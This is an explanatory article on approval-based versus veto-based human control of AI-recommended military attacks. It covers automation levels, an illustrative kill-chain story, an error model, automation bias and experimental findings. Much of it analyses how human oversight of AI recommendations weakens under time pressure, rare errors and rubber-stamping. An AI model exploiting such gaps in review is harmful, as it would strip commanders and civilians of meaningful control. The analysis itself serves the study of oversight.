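# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control of attack options recommended by AI

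## How machines recommend attacks, and what "in the loop" and "on the loop" mean

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control are two ways of dividing the decision to attack between a person and a computer. With a human in the loop, no attack goes ahead until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, an attack goes ahead unless a supervising person stops it in time. People mostly debate the difference in connection with autonomous weapons, which can select and strike targets by themselves, but it matters just as much for software that only proposes what to attack. Such software is usually called a decision support system, a program that analyses data and suggests actions that a person may accept or reject. In war, it may suggest an attack option, which pairs a target with a weapon or unit, a time and an expected effect.

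Computers have made proposals of this kind for decades. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a primer for the US Army on automated air defence, describes an early command system named Missile Minder, which recommended which units should engage which incoming threats. Its operators could also let it generate the orders automatically. The Patriot missile, which the Army fielded in the early 1980s, moved part of that logic into the weapon system itself, so that a crew could deal with more threats in less time. Those computers dealt with airborne threats. Current software also draws on phone records, video and social media, and may propose a particular person as a target.

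### One attack from start to finish

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, an interactive feature by the conflict monitor Airwars and the AI Now Institute, follows a fictional attack through six stages: data, surveillance, identification, selection, strike and assessment. "Kill chain" is military jargon for the steps from finding a target to hitting it. Both organisations are critical of military AI and chose details that show what can go wrong, so the story does not show how often things go wrong. They state that advanced militaries already use the technology in the story, including in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran.

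In the story, an army is watching a town in a neighbouring country from which enemy forces have launched attacks. Software that compares satellite images for changes has flagged twelve sites in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. The army draws a line around the centre on a digital map, and software then logs every phone that crosses it. One day a phone enters the area and sends a text message. A translation program renders part of the message as "launching soon", which sets off an emergency procedure. The analyst on shift does not speak the dialect, and the translator is away.

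Registration data link the phone to a 30-year-old man, Christo. The army runs a program that rates residents from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy force. It has already given Christo a seven, and it classes everyone rated seven or higher as a member. The analyst has three minutes to confirm or reject that rating. The evidence includes a couple of posts that might endorse the enemy, six calls to enemy personnel in two weeks and three trips near a base. The analyst looks at only some of it before confirming the rating. Command sends a drone. Its vision software picks out trucks, crates and four men of military age, and the analyst recommends a strike before the convoy leaves.

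Suppose the army has a second program that matches targets with weapons. It pairs each truck, and the building, with every weapon in range. It discards the pairs that would take too long or exceed a set limit on expected civilian deaths, then ranks the rest. The officer in charge receives three options. The drone can hit the lead truck with a missile within two minutes. Artillery can hit the loading yard in four minutes, and would probably destroy all three trucks and the centre. An aircraft can bomb the convoy on the open road in fifteen minutes, if the convoy is still on that road by then. The officer chooses the first option and the drone fires. Image software compares the yard before and after the strike and reports one truck destroyed. That damage assessment goes back into the system, which may now propose a second strike.

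The officer made one decision, and software had shaped it at nearly every earlier step. It had filtered out the satellite images that showed no changes, the phones outside the line, the residents with a score of six or less and the slower weapons. It had also recommended a classification for Christo and ranked the three strikes. Nobody saw what the filters removed, though a person saw most of what passed through them, if only for a moment. Much of the public argument has been about two real systems, Lavender in Israel and Maven in the United States.

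### Ten levels of automation

Engineers had a scale for this kind of arrangement long before anyone applied it to air strikes. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) set out an early version for remote-controlled vehicles that search for and recover objects under water. The table follows Thomas Sheridan's later version, which Hawley and colleagues reproduce. The right-hand column applies each level to the officer and the trucks.

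| Level | What the computer does | The officer and the trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The officer plans the strike from maps and radio reports |
| 2 | Offers the complete set of possible actions | Every possible pairing of target and weapon is on the screen |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Three options are on the screen |
| 4 | Suggests one | Only the missile strike is on the screen; the officer still has to order it |
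| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The officer presses "approve" and the drone fires |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | A countdown runs, and the drone fires unless the officer presses "stop" |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | The drone fires and a message follows |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The officer learns of the strike by asking |
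| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if the computer so decides | The officer may or may not learn of the strike |
| 10 | Does everything and ignores the person | The officer has no part in it |

Approval, or the human in the loop, is level 5, and veto, or the human on the loop, is level 6. The levels differ in what happens if the officer does nothing, though the two screens could look almost the same, with one proposed strike and one button. At level 5 the system needs the officer's approval to attack, so an officer who is distracted, undecided or cut off by a broken radio link prevents the attack by not answering, but may lose the target if time runs out. At level 6 the system attacks unless the officer stops it, so an officer who runs out of time has in effect consented. The time a supervisor has to stop an attack before the system carries it out is called the veto window.

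Levels 2 to 4 also leave the choice to a person, and on a broad reading they keep a human in the loop, since no strike happens without a person's order. They differ in how many options that person sees. At level 2 the officer can compare the missile with the aircraft, and both with options that the software would have ranked near the bottom. At level 3 the officer can compare only the three options the software has kept. At level 4 the officer sees one option and can approve it, reject it, or think of an alternative without help, which leaves full power to refuse but very little to choose from. Level 5 builds on level 4 by having the computer carry out the action it suggested.

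Sheridan thought that laymen wrongly see automation as all or nothing, and the scale corrects that. Its weakness is that it gives one number to a whole process. Critics later proposed rating four kinds of work separately: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. In the attack on the trucks, the officer's choice of weapon was at level 3, but the sorting of satellite images was far higher up the scale, since the software discarded the uneventful ones without telling anyone. An army that calls such a strike "human in the loop" correctly describes the last step but leaves out the earlier ones.

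*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the software that fuses the sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system, along with the drone that delivers the explosive. A definition that covers only the drone would class the officer's strike as an ordinary remote-controlled one.

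### "On the loop" and the older idea of supervisory control

Supervisory control is the older and broader term. Hawley and colleagues trace it to a problem in spaceflight. Signals between the ground and a distant craft take minutes or hours, so controllers cannot steer it in real time. Sheridan proposed that an onboard computer handle the moment-to-moment control while people on the ground set its goals and occasionally check the results. The term now applies to any arrangement in which a person intermittently directs and monitors an automated process.

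Sheridan gave the supervisor five jobs: planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening when something goes wrong, and learning from the outcome. A veto uses only monitoring and intervening. An officer who decides which roads the drones will watch and what they should treat as suspicious is exercising supervisory control, even if every later strike needs separate approval. Hawley and colleagues describe a continuum from manual control to full automation with loose human oversight, and expect operators to move along it during a single battle. In Sheridan's terms, a Patriot operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode against a ballistic missile is "trading" control. The computer takes over the task completely, which leaves the question of when the person should take it back.

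The term "on the loop" entered this field later. By 2009 US Air Force planners were using "man on the loop" as another name for supervisory control. Engadget's *US Air Force says decision-making attack drones will be here by 2047* (2009) reported that, under their long-range plan, people would increasingly monitor events while keeping the authority and ability to override the machine, a role that already leaned towards a veto. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report calling for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, set out the three categories that many writers have used since. A human-in-the-loop weapon selects targets and delivers force only on a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon does so under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon does so with no human input or interaction.

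For any single strike, levels 7 to 10 belong to that last category, because the person learns of the strike too late to stop it or never learns of it. These levels can still form part of supervisory control in the wide sense. An officer who gets a message after the first truck explodes may be able to stop the drone before it attacks the second. Human Rights Watch's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013) describes an operator with the power to "intervene and terminate engagements". That wording could cover both an officer who can veto a strike beforehand and one who can only break off an attack already under way.

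CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" had never appeared in American defence policy. It was published before the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the older directive. Just Security's mid-2026 analysis, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, roughly matches "in the loop" to the Pentagon's category of semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones.

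A speaker who says "on the loop" may be referring to flying the aircraft rather than deciding whether to attack, as two examples show. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Keeping the Human Involved*, an Air Force colonel says that pilots must move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", meaning that one pilot should look after a whole fleet of small drones that largely fly themselves. He adds that a human will still decide on air strikes, so his pilots would remain in the loop for that task. Just Security reports that the arms company Anduril marketed its Altius drone, which can run an entire mission by itself, as having an "operator on the loop". According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, however, the operator must still make the final call on whether to engage, which is control by approval. A commander could switch the same aircraft to control by veto by changing the procedure,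 so the form of control depends on how a force runs the machine as well as on what the machine can do.

### Three hard cases

An officer who approves forty targets with one signature is in the loop if the list names forty particular objects at particular places and the system strikes only those, because a person has then approved each attack. The approval may still be rushed or out of date. If the officer spends on the whole list the three minutes that the analyst had for Christo, each target gets four and a half seconds. A building that was a command post at dawn can have families sheltering in it by evening. These are serious objections to the quality of the approval, but they don't mean the officer is out of the loop.

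The answer changes when the officer approves a description and the machine later identifies the targets that fit it. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered for cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that supposedly belonged to it, the link between the commander's judgement and each strike has arguably broken, because software determines whether each tank was part of the formation the commander approved. A human is on the loop for such a strike only if somebody is watching and can call the drone off. The broader the description, the more of the selection is left to the machine, and approving "any armoured vehicle" leaves it nearly all of the selection.

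The second case is the officer with the trucks, who approves each strike individually but picks from a list that the software has already cut down. This is human-in-the-loop control by any of the definitions above. The officer can catch a bad option on the screen and can refuse all three, but cannot choose an option that never appeared. Perhaps the best course was to follow the trucks for an hour and see where the crates went. If the program only pairs targets with weapons, waiting is not on the list, and an officer with two minutes may not think of it. Approval therefore protects against bad options on the list much better than against missing ones. Human staff officers also narrow the options before a commander sees them, but the commander can ask them what they left out and why. The officer can find this out from the software only if its designers kept the discarded options accessible.

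In the third case, a commander sets limits in advance and then watches the attacks on a screen. For example, the drones may be allowed to strike any truck that leaves the community centre on the northern road between eight and ten in the evening. This is not approval, because approval means that a person agrees to the attack itself, and here nobody has judged any particular truck, which could be carrying food. There is a reasonable argument that it is approval, since the commander has decided what the drones will attack, where and when, much like an officer who orders a barrage on a stretch of road. If the system announces each strike and leaves time to stop it, the commander has a veto. If the screen only shows the explosions, this is level 7, and the commander cannot control individual strikes after eight o'clock. The term "supervisory control" covers both versions, so it is too broad to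 distinguish them.

Even a real veto may be weak in practice. *Losing Humanity* counts a weapon as fully autonomous if a human is nominally on the loop but supervision is so limited that the human is effectively out of it. The report cites Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer who favours such weapons but wrote that oversight fails if the operator is a mere rubber stamp. A commander who only watches may have trouble supervising. Hawley and colleagues cite research on vigilance in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep their visual attention on a quiet display for more than about half an hour, and the commander's evening lasts two hours. They add that a person whom the designers have left without a coherent set of tasks in normal operation is unlikely to step in effectively when something breaks.

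### Names for the mistakes

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking it. Hawley and colleagues take the idea from the psychologists Mosier and Skitka, who noted in 1996 that operators who rely on automated decisions can become less attentive to information that contradicts those decisions. The bias produces two kinds of error. An error of commission is following a wrong recommendation, as the analyst who confirmed Christo's score did if Christo is a civilian. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine gave no alert. An officer makes this error by taking the lack of a warning as proof that the yard is empty when a family's van, which the software did not mark, is standing next to the lead truck. Under a veto, an officer can make an error of commission without acting, by letting the countdown run out.

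The opposite failing is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting machine advice that one should have followed. An officer shows it by distrusting the ranking and calling in the artillery when the small missile was the better choice, which could kill everyone in the community centre. An override is therefore not always a sign of healthy human judgement.

A single wrong strike does not prove automation bias either. A careful person who relies on a very accurate system will occasionally follow it into an error, and may still have been reasonable to rely on it. Counting how often people agree with the machine is also not enough. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations and 90 of them are right. One officer rejects the ten wrong ones. Another follows all ten wrong ones and rejects ten of the right ones. Both have accepted 90 recommendations, but the first has made no mistakes and the second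 has made twenty. To tell them apart, an investigator has to know which recommendations were correct. An experimenter can arrange that in advance, but after an air strike it may take months to find out, and it may never be known.

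## What approval and veto imply for errors when time is short

A calculation can show when approval and veto lead to different numbers of wrong attacks. Suppose a program recommends N attacks an hour, and a share e of them are wrong, meaning that a commander who knew all the facts would refuse them. An officer has time to review a share r of the recommendations properly, and each review of a wrong one has a chance d of catching the error. Assume for the moment that the officer never rejects a sound recommendation.

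Under approval, any option the officer doesn't reach lapses. A wrong attack happens only if the officer reviews a wrong recommendation and misses the error:

Wrong attacks an hour under approval = N × e × r × (1 − d)

Under veto, any option the officer doesn't reach goes ahead. A wrong recommendation becomes an attack unless the officer both reviews it and catches the error:

Wrong attacks an hour under veto = N × e × (1 − r × d)

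The difference between the two is N × e × (1 − r), the number of wrong recommendations that nobody reviewed, and it does not depend on the reviewer's skill. If the officer has time to review every recommendation, r is 1 and the two forms let through the same number of wrong attacks. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, reached a similar result by modeling a weapon that sorts the objects it detects into targets and non-targets. Their model does not include time, so both forms can give the operator the same influence over the outcome.

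### A worked example

The numbers here are invented for illustration. The program makes 60 recommendations an hour, and 5% of them, or three, are wrong. A review takes three minutes, so the officer can review 20 of the 60. A review catches an error 80% of the time.

| Case | Wrong attacks an hour, approval | Wrong attacks an hour, veto | Sound attacks an hour, approval | Sound attacks an hour, veto |
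|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-minute reviews of 20 options | 0.2 | 2.2 | 19 | 57 |
| The same, but the officer approves the other 40 unread | 2.2 | 2.2 | 57 | 57 |
| One-minute reviews of all 60 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 57 | 57 |
| All 60 reviewed, but bias cuts d to 0.3 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 57 | 57 |

In the first case, approval prevents two wrong attacks an hour but also prevents 38 sound ones. Under approval, shortening reviews to one minute triples the wrong attacks from 0.2 to 0.6 an hour, but only because three times as many attacks go ahead. About one attack in a hundred is wrong at either review length, compared with about one in 27 under veto with three-minute reviews.

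In the second row, the officer is still formally in the loop, but the result is the same as under veto. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (2019) describes how this may happen. A user studies the list of options the first few times, but after often finding the right one at the top, starts selecting it automatically, especially under time pressure. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) adds that the number of items each officer has to monitor depends on the software's output rather than the number of staff, so officers have the least time to intervene when the fighting is fastest. It recommends recording how often operators reject recommendations, and why. In the example, an officer who reviewed all sixty recommendations would reject two or three an hour. An officer who has rejected none all week is probably either not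 reviewing them or missing nearly all the errors.

The last row shows the effect automation bias could have. An officer who looks at every option but catches only 30% of the errors lets through nearly as many wrong attacks as an officer under veto who has time to review only a third of the options. How often people follow bad advice has to be measured in experiments.

### What the model leaves out

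The model assumes that errors are spread evenly, but real ones may come in clusters. If an update makes the software misclassify ambulances as army trucks, half the options in a given hour can be wrong after a week with few errors. The model also counts a wrong attack on an empty shed the same as one on a full apartment block. Officers also sometimes reject sound options. If they wrongly refuse one in ten of those they review, sound attacks fall to about 17 an hour under approval and 55 under veto.

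The third row of the table assumes, optimistically, that a one-minute review is as good as a three-minute one. Under veto, only the product r × d matters, so a glance at all sixty options that catches 27% of the errors does as well as a careful look at twenty that catches 80%. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) has some evidence that quick checks are more effective than they seem, though its reviewers were AI models looking for planted errors in financial statements. They caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. An officer may catch fewer errors in a quick check, particularly of video.

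The model also assumes that the officer picks options at random. *Queue & AI*, a 2026 paper on how AI drafts move through an office, assumes instead that an experienced reviewer can often gauge a draft's risk at a glance. In its queueing model, reviewers become more selective about what they check as the backlog grows, so r depends on how busy they are. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) uses the software's confidence scores to choose which decisions to audit, and unaudited decisions take effect, as they do under veto. It aims to keep errors below a set limit with as few audits as possible, and assumes that auditors catch every error in the decisions they check.

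Under veto, the officer should first review the recommendations most likely to be wrong. The same order would waste time under approval, because the officer would spend it refusing doubtful options while good ones lapsed. A force that switches from one form to the other may therefore have to reverse its list. Neither order helps the officer catch errors in recommendations to which the software assigns high confidence.

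### Rare errors and the incentive to check

The officer in the example catches one error for every 25 recommendations reviewed, which takes 75 minutes. If better software gets only one recommendation in 200 wrong, each catch takes 250 reviews, or twelve and a half hours. If errors become rare enough, checking looks like a waste of time. *Counting the Bandages* gives an example in which a full check takes 27 minutes and skipping it loses an expected 30 minutes when 5% of drafts are defective. On those figures, a full check takes more time than it saves once the error rate drops below 4.5%. A wrong air strike does far more harm than a defective draft, so the threshold should be much lower, but the officer's time is also more valuable if each review leaves another option unchecked.

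Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalize this in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. In their model, a worker receives an answer from an AI system and decides how much effort to spend checking it, which the employer cannot observe. The AI is wrong with probability p and the worker's effort catches an error with probability q, so the final answer is wrong with probability p × (1 − q), as in the model above when every option is reviewed. They prove that if pay depends only on the accuracy of the answers, the pay needed to sustain a given level of effort grows without limit as p approaches zero. If pay rises linearly with the number of correct answers, the required pay grows at least in proportion to 1/p. Armies do not pay officers by the strike, but a penalty for wrong attacks works in much the same way, because an officer who never checks will seldom be caught if errors are rare. Conscience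 may matter more than pay when lives are at stake, which the proof does not cover.

Even willing people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could still tell them from other objects about as well, but were much readier to answer that no target was there. This shift was larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. Officers rarely get such prompt feedback, so the laboratory figures may overstate the effect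 in war. The pooled studies also showed signs of publication bias.

Attention may also depend on what happened a few minutes earlier. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people supervised an AI agent that wrote code and sometimes left a hidden defect. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects straight after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The samples are too small to settle much, but they suggest that d can fall quickly after a run of good recommendations.

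One remedy is to plant errors. Yin and colleagues propose making the AI's answer deliberately wrong on a small share of tasks and paying a bonus for catching those errors. The incentive to check then depends on how many errors the employer plants, however good the AI becomes. Airports already insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of passengers' bags. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) found that planted targets made people better at finding rare real ones, but mainly when the two looked alike. An army would therefore have to guess what its software's next mistake will look like. It would also have to ensure that a missed test never led to a real attack, and the tests would use up some of the officer's twenty reviews.

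Less reliable software is not necessarily safer, although Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports that organisations may rationally prefer it because it keeps people engaged. In the worked example, if only 1% of recommendations were wrong, an officer who checked nothing would let through 0.6 wrong attacks an hour, the same number as a diligent officer who reviews every option when 5% are wrong.

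The greater danger is that better software brings more recommendations. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) describes a review agency that receives three times as many applications and halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half. The same change to the worked example gives 180 recommendations an hour, 2.5% of them wrong, while the officer still manages twenty reviews. Wrong attacks under veto rise from 2.2 to 4.1 an hour, while under approval they fall from 0.2 to 0.1. Under approval, the extra recommendations lapse unless someone starts approving them unread.

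### What reviewers can see, and whether a second one helps

Reviewers can catch only errors that show in the information they see. In the story of Christo, the analyst read "launching soon" in a machine translation. If the translation was wrong, three more minutes with the English sentence would not have revealed the error, but thirty seconds with someone who spoke the dialect might have. Suppose that half of all wrong recommendations come from faulty data that also appears on the reviewer's screen. Then d cannot exceed 0.5, however careful the reviewer is. If the reviewer catches 80% of the other half, d is 0.4, and reviewing all sixty options lets through 1.8 wrong attacks an hour, instead of 0.6 when d is 0.8.

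Douer and Meyer's model is more favourable to the human, since it gives the operator a separate source of information, such as a camera where the machine uses radar. They measure the operator's influence as the share of uncertainty about whether an attack will happen that remains once the machine's classification is known. At zero, the machine's output fully determines whether an attack happens. If the machine is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, and both judge the consequences of mistakes the same way, the operator's share drops below 20%. The model's operator is perfectly rational and follows the machine because it is usually right, so low influence does not indicate laziness, but it does imply that a person adds little without some knowledge or skill that the machine lacks.

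The same goes for a second approver. If each of two officers catches 80% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 96%. If both read the same mistranslated message, the figure could stay at 80%. Adding people can even increase the share of errors missed. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) found this in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51% of them on average, and a majority vote among seven students missed more. The students shared a bias, and when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, a majority vote is wrong even more often.

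A rule that lets any one officer stop the attack avoids this, but it also blocks more sound attacks. A table in *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) shows how this works when an operator and a machine can each block a strike. A protected target is hit only if both fail to recognise it as protected, while a legitimate attack is blocked if either wrongly identifies the target as protected. If two officers each refused one sound option in ten, independently of each other, together they would block 19% of sound options.

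The second reviewer could also be software. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, suggests an AI "red team" that constantly challenges targeting recommendations on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), which is about AI systems that review code, argues that such reviewers must differ from the system they check and must have something outside it to check against. A red team that reads the same phone records as the targeting program might differ from it, but would have nothing outside it to check against.

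Reviewers also cannot restore a missing option, such as following the trucks. Even with r and d both at 1, review in the model only removes bad recommendations. War on the Rocks calls this the "triage trap". It also describes a hypothetical strike on a senior commander that is lawful and accurately aimed but would wreck secret ceasefire talks in which he is taking part. A reviewer who checks only whether the strike is lawful will count it as sound.

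### The case for veto control

The best argument for veto comes from the saturation attack, in which an enemy fires more missiles at once than defenders can consider one by one. Suppose thirty arrive within two minutes and an officer needs twenty seconds to check each. Under approval the officer can authorise six interceptions, and the other twenty-four missiles get through. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) recommends approval for separate decisions with long gaps between them, and supervision where human decisions may be too slow. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* extends the argument to competition between armies, arguing that a force that waits for human approval will not keep up with an enemy willing to let machines decide without it.

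Failing to carry out a justified attack can also kill people, for instance when the artillery battery it would have destroyed keeps firing. Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* describes targeting as a trade-off between failing to identify a real threat and seeing one where none exists, and suggests that carefully set rules may make this trade-off more consistently than a person under stress. Human intervention can also do harm. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, notes that the US Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

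In the model, the only difference between veto and approval is that unreviewed options go ahead under veto. At an error rate of 5%, those options include nineteen sound attacks for every wrong one, so veto is better only if a wrong attack does less than nineteen times as much harm as a sound attack does good. Intercepting a missile on its way to a city may well meet that condition, especially as few other objects look like a ballistic missile on radar and the error rate may be far below 5%. A strike on a man whom software has rated seven out of ten is much less likely to meet it, and the army can often wait and find him again.

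A veto also preserves little human control when time is very short. The officer facing thirty missiles can check at most six before the interceptors launch, so at least twenty-four interceptions are unsupervised. Accident inquiries have examined how little time a Patriot crew can have to veto an engagement. According to War on the Rocks, automated air defences complete engagements without human intervention only within a narrow range of conditions and under parameters that a person has set in advance. Any safety these systems have comes mostly from those limits.

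In air defence, the enemy determines how many decisions must be made at once. An army choosing what to bomb has more control over the pace and can add reviewers. War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in twenty-four hours, a widely cited figure for the recent war between the United States and Iran, leaves about 86 seconds for each decision. That is true if one person makes all the decisions in turn. A thousand three-minute reviews take fifty hours of work, which seven officers could do in eight-hour shifts. If a proper review takes an hour, the army needs 125 officers or has to carry out fewer strikes.

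## Laboratory experiments with ranked recommendations and veto control

Experimenters can measure d, the chance that a review catches an error, because they choose which of a machine's recommendations will be wrong. The calculation above used invented numbers for d. Psychologists and engineers have run such experiments since at least 1990. Many of the experiments compare giving people recommendations with giving them only information, but very few compare requiring a person's approval with allowing a veto.

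### Ranked lists of targets and weapons

Missy Cummings, an engineer then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), studied the Tomahawk, a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight. In her *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004), people had to choose which of 8 to 16 missiles to send to a new target. Some worked from a ranked list, and others from a list that the software had only filtered. Both groups were in the loop because a person made the final choice. Cummings and Mitchell later cited the study in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* as a demonstration of automation bias under time pressure.

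In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a draft chapter from the mid-2000s, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan report that Tomahawk operators performed significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, and understood less of what was going on. The drop appeared whether new targets came every two minutes or every four, so halving the pace of decisions did not make up for having too many missiles to track.

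Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) tested rankings in more detail, with 18 people. They used a simulated "sensor-to-shooter" task, named after the military term for the path from detecting a target to firing at it. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, describe the set-up. A map showed enemy units, friendly battalions, artillery and a headquarters. For each decision, the participant had to identify the most dangerous enemy unit and pick a friendly unit to attack it. The computer gave one of four kinds of support:

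- a list of possible pairings with facts about each, such as the distance between the units, but no ranking
- a list of all possible pairings, ranked from best to worst
- the three best pairings
- the single best pairing

The recommendations were right 80% of the time in one condition and 60% in the other. When the recommendations were right, people chose faster and more accurately with them than with the unranked list, and the gain in accuracy grew as the computer narrowed the choice. When the recommendations were wrong, accuracy fell steeply with all three ranked forms, but not with the unranked list. The fall was greater in the 80% condition, presumably because people had learned to trust the more reliable aid.

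Parasuraman, who worked on the experiment, and his co-authors conclude that designers should automate such decisions at a "moderate level" that leaves room for the operator's own judgement. The results support a stricter conclusion, because even people who could see every pairing, ranked from best to worst, were less accurate when the ranking was wrong. Showing an officer more options may therefore give little protection against a wrong recommendation if the software still marks one option as the best.

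Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo offer two explanations. The first is that a person with an unranked list has to work out the value of each option and keeps looking at the underlying facts, while a person with a recommendation may stop looking at them. The second is that a person with a recommendation may also stop thinking of options the computer has not offered, which would make missing options, such as following the trucks for an hour, even harder to notice. Both are plausible, but the experiment measured what people chose and how quickly, so it does not show what they had considered.

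A ranking can improve decisions overall even if it makes them worse when it is wrong. In a made-up example, people choose correctly 85% of the time from an unranked list. With a ranked list, they choose correctly 95% of the time when the top option is right and 60% of the time when it is wrong. If the ranking is right in 80% of cases, they choose correctly 88% of the time overall, which is better than with no ranking. If it is right in 60% of cases, they choose correctly only 81% of the time, which is worse. The ranking helps only if it is right more than about 71% of the time.

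An army that looked only at overall accuracy would adopt the ranking that is right in 80% of cases, but when that ranking was wrong, its officers would make mistakes 40% of the time instead of 15%.

### Facts compared with instructions

In an earlier air-defence experiment, Crocoll and Coury (1990) had people identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. One version of the decision aid gave information about the aircraft's status, and the other recommended an identification. According to Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo, the aid's mistakes hurt performance more when it gave a recommendation.

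In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty* (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001), 27 pilots flew simulator approaches during which ice formed on the aircraft. Some had a status display that showed where the ice was, some had a command display that showed how to respond, and some had no aid. Pilots with either display did better than those without an aid when the display was accurate, and worse when it was wrong. An inaccurate command display did more harm than an inaccurate status display.

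In the icing study, however, false status information also did harm. People who are given only facts do their own reasoning, but they will still reach bad conclusions when a fact is wrong. In the story of Christo, removing his score of seven would have forced the analyst to weigh the calls and trips separately, but it would not have corrected the translation "launching soon".

The most useful pooled analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, combined 18 experiments. More automation generally improved performance while the automation worked, but worsened performance and awareness of the situation when it failed. These losses were most likely when the automation went beyond analysing information and began selecting actions. A program crosses that boundary when it goes from displaying a truck's movements to proposing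 to bomb the truck. Because the experiments covered many kinds of task, the analysis cannot provide an error rate for officers approving strikes.

Another pooled analysis, *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (2007) by Cummings, Bruni and colleagues, examines how many unmanned vehicles one person can handle. It combines studies of single operators to work out which layers of the job a computer has to take over, from keeping a drone in the air to managing its mission. Its advice on how many drones to give each operator does not show how many bad targets that operator would fail to catch.

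### Silent aids and false instructions

The best-known measurement of automation bias comes from a study unrelated to weapons. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave student volunteers a simulated flight task that included watching a set of gauges. Some volunteers had a monitoring aid, a program that announced events on the gauges and recommended responses. The aid was highly reliable but not perfect. The gauges were always right, and all the volunteers could see them.

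People using the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while people without the aid missed 3% of them. Because both groups had the same gauges, this is the clearest evidence that an aid can cause errors of omission.

The aid also sometimes recommended an action that the gauges contradicted. Participants followed those recommendations 65% of the time, even though doing so went against their training. This rate of commission errors is high, but it is harder to interpret than the omission rate because people without an aid had no false recommendation to follow, and so provide no comparison. In the worked example above, an officer who reviewed every recommendation but caught errors at the same rate, a d of 0.35, would let through about two wrong attacks an hour under approval or veto.

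Officers in a real command post might do better or worse than the students. They have trained habits that the students lack, and lives depend on their decisions, while the simulation put no one at risk. But the students could have caught every error by looking at a gauge. An officer seldom has a source that is always right, and may have to telephone another unit or wait for a drone to get a second view.

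The omission result is also relevant to approval, which makes the officer look at what the program proposes. If the program usually marks civilians, the officer has a reason to stop looking for unmarked ones, like the family in the van.

### Planning strikes against the clock

Time pressure makes people use automation more, though they do not necessarily use it badly. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, a study from the late 2000s, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match Tomahawk missiles with missions, with too few missiles for all the missions. Each missile had to have the right warhead and navigation equipment for its mission. A good plan also accounted for the mission's priority, the missile's chance of hitting and how soon its ship was due in port. Participants could build the plan by hand or ask the computer for one. The computer's plan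 always met the warhead and navigation requirements but was usually not the best available.

Each participant did two five-minute exercises. In one, new orders arrived after three and a half minutes and reversed the missions' order of priority, leaving ninety seconds to revise the plan. Among the 16 participants with usable data, the odds of calling on the automation were twice as high under time pressure, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 1.16 to 3.42. The quality of the finished plans did not differ significantly.

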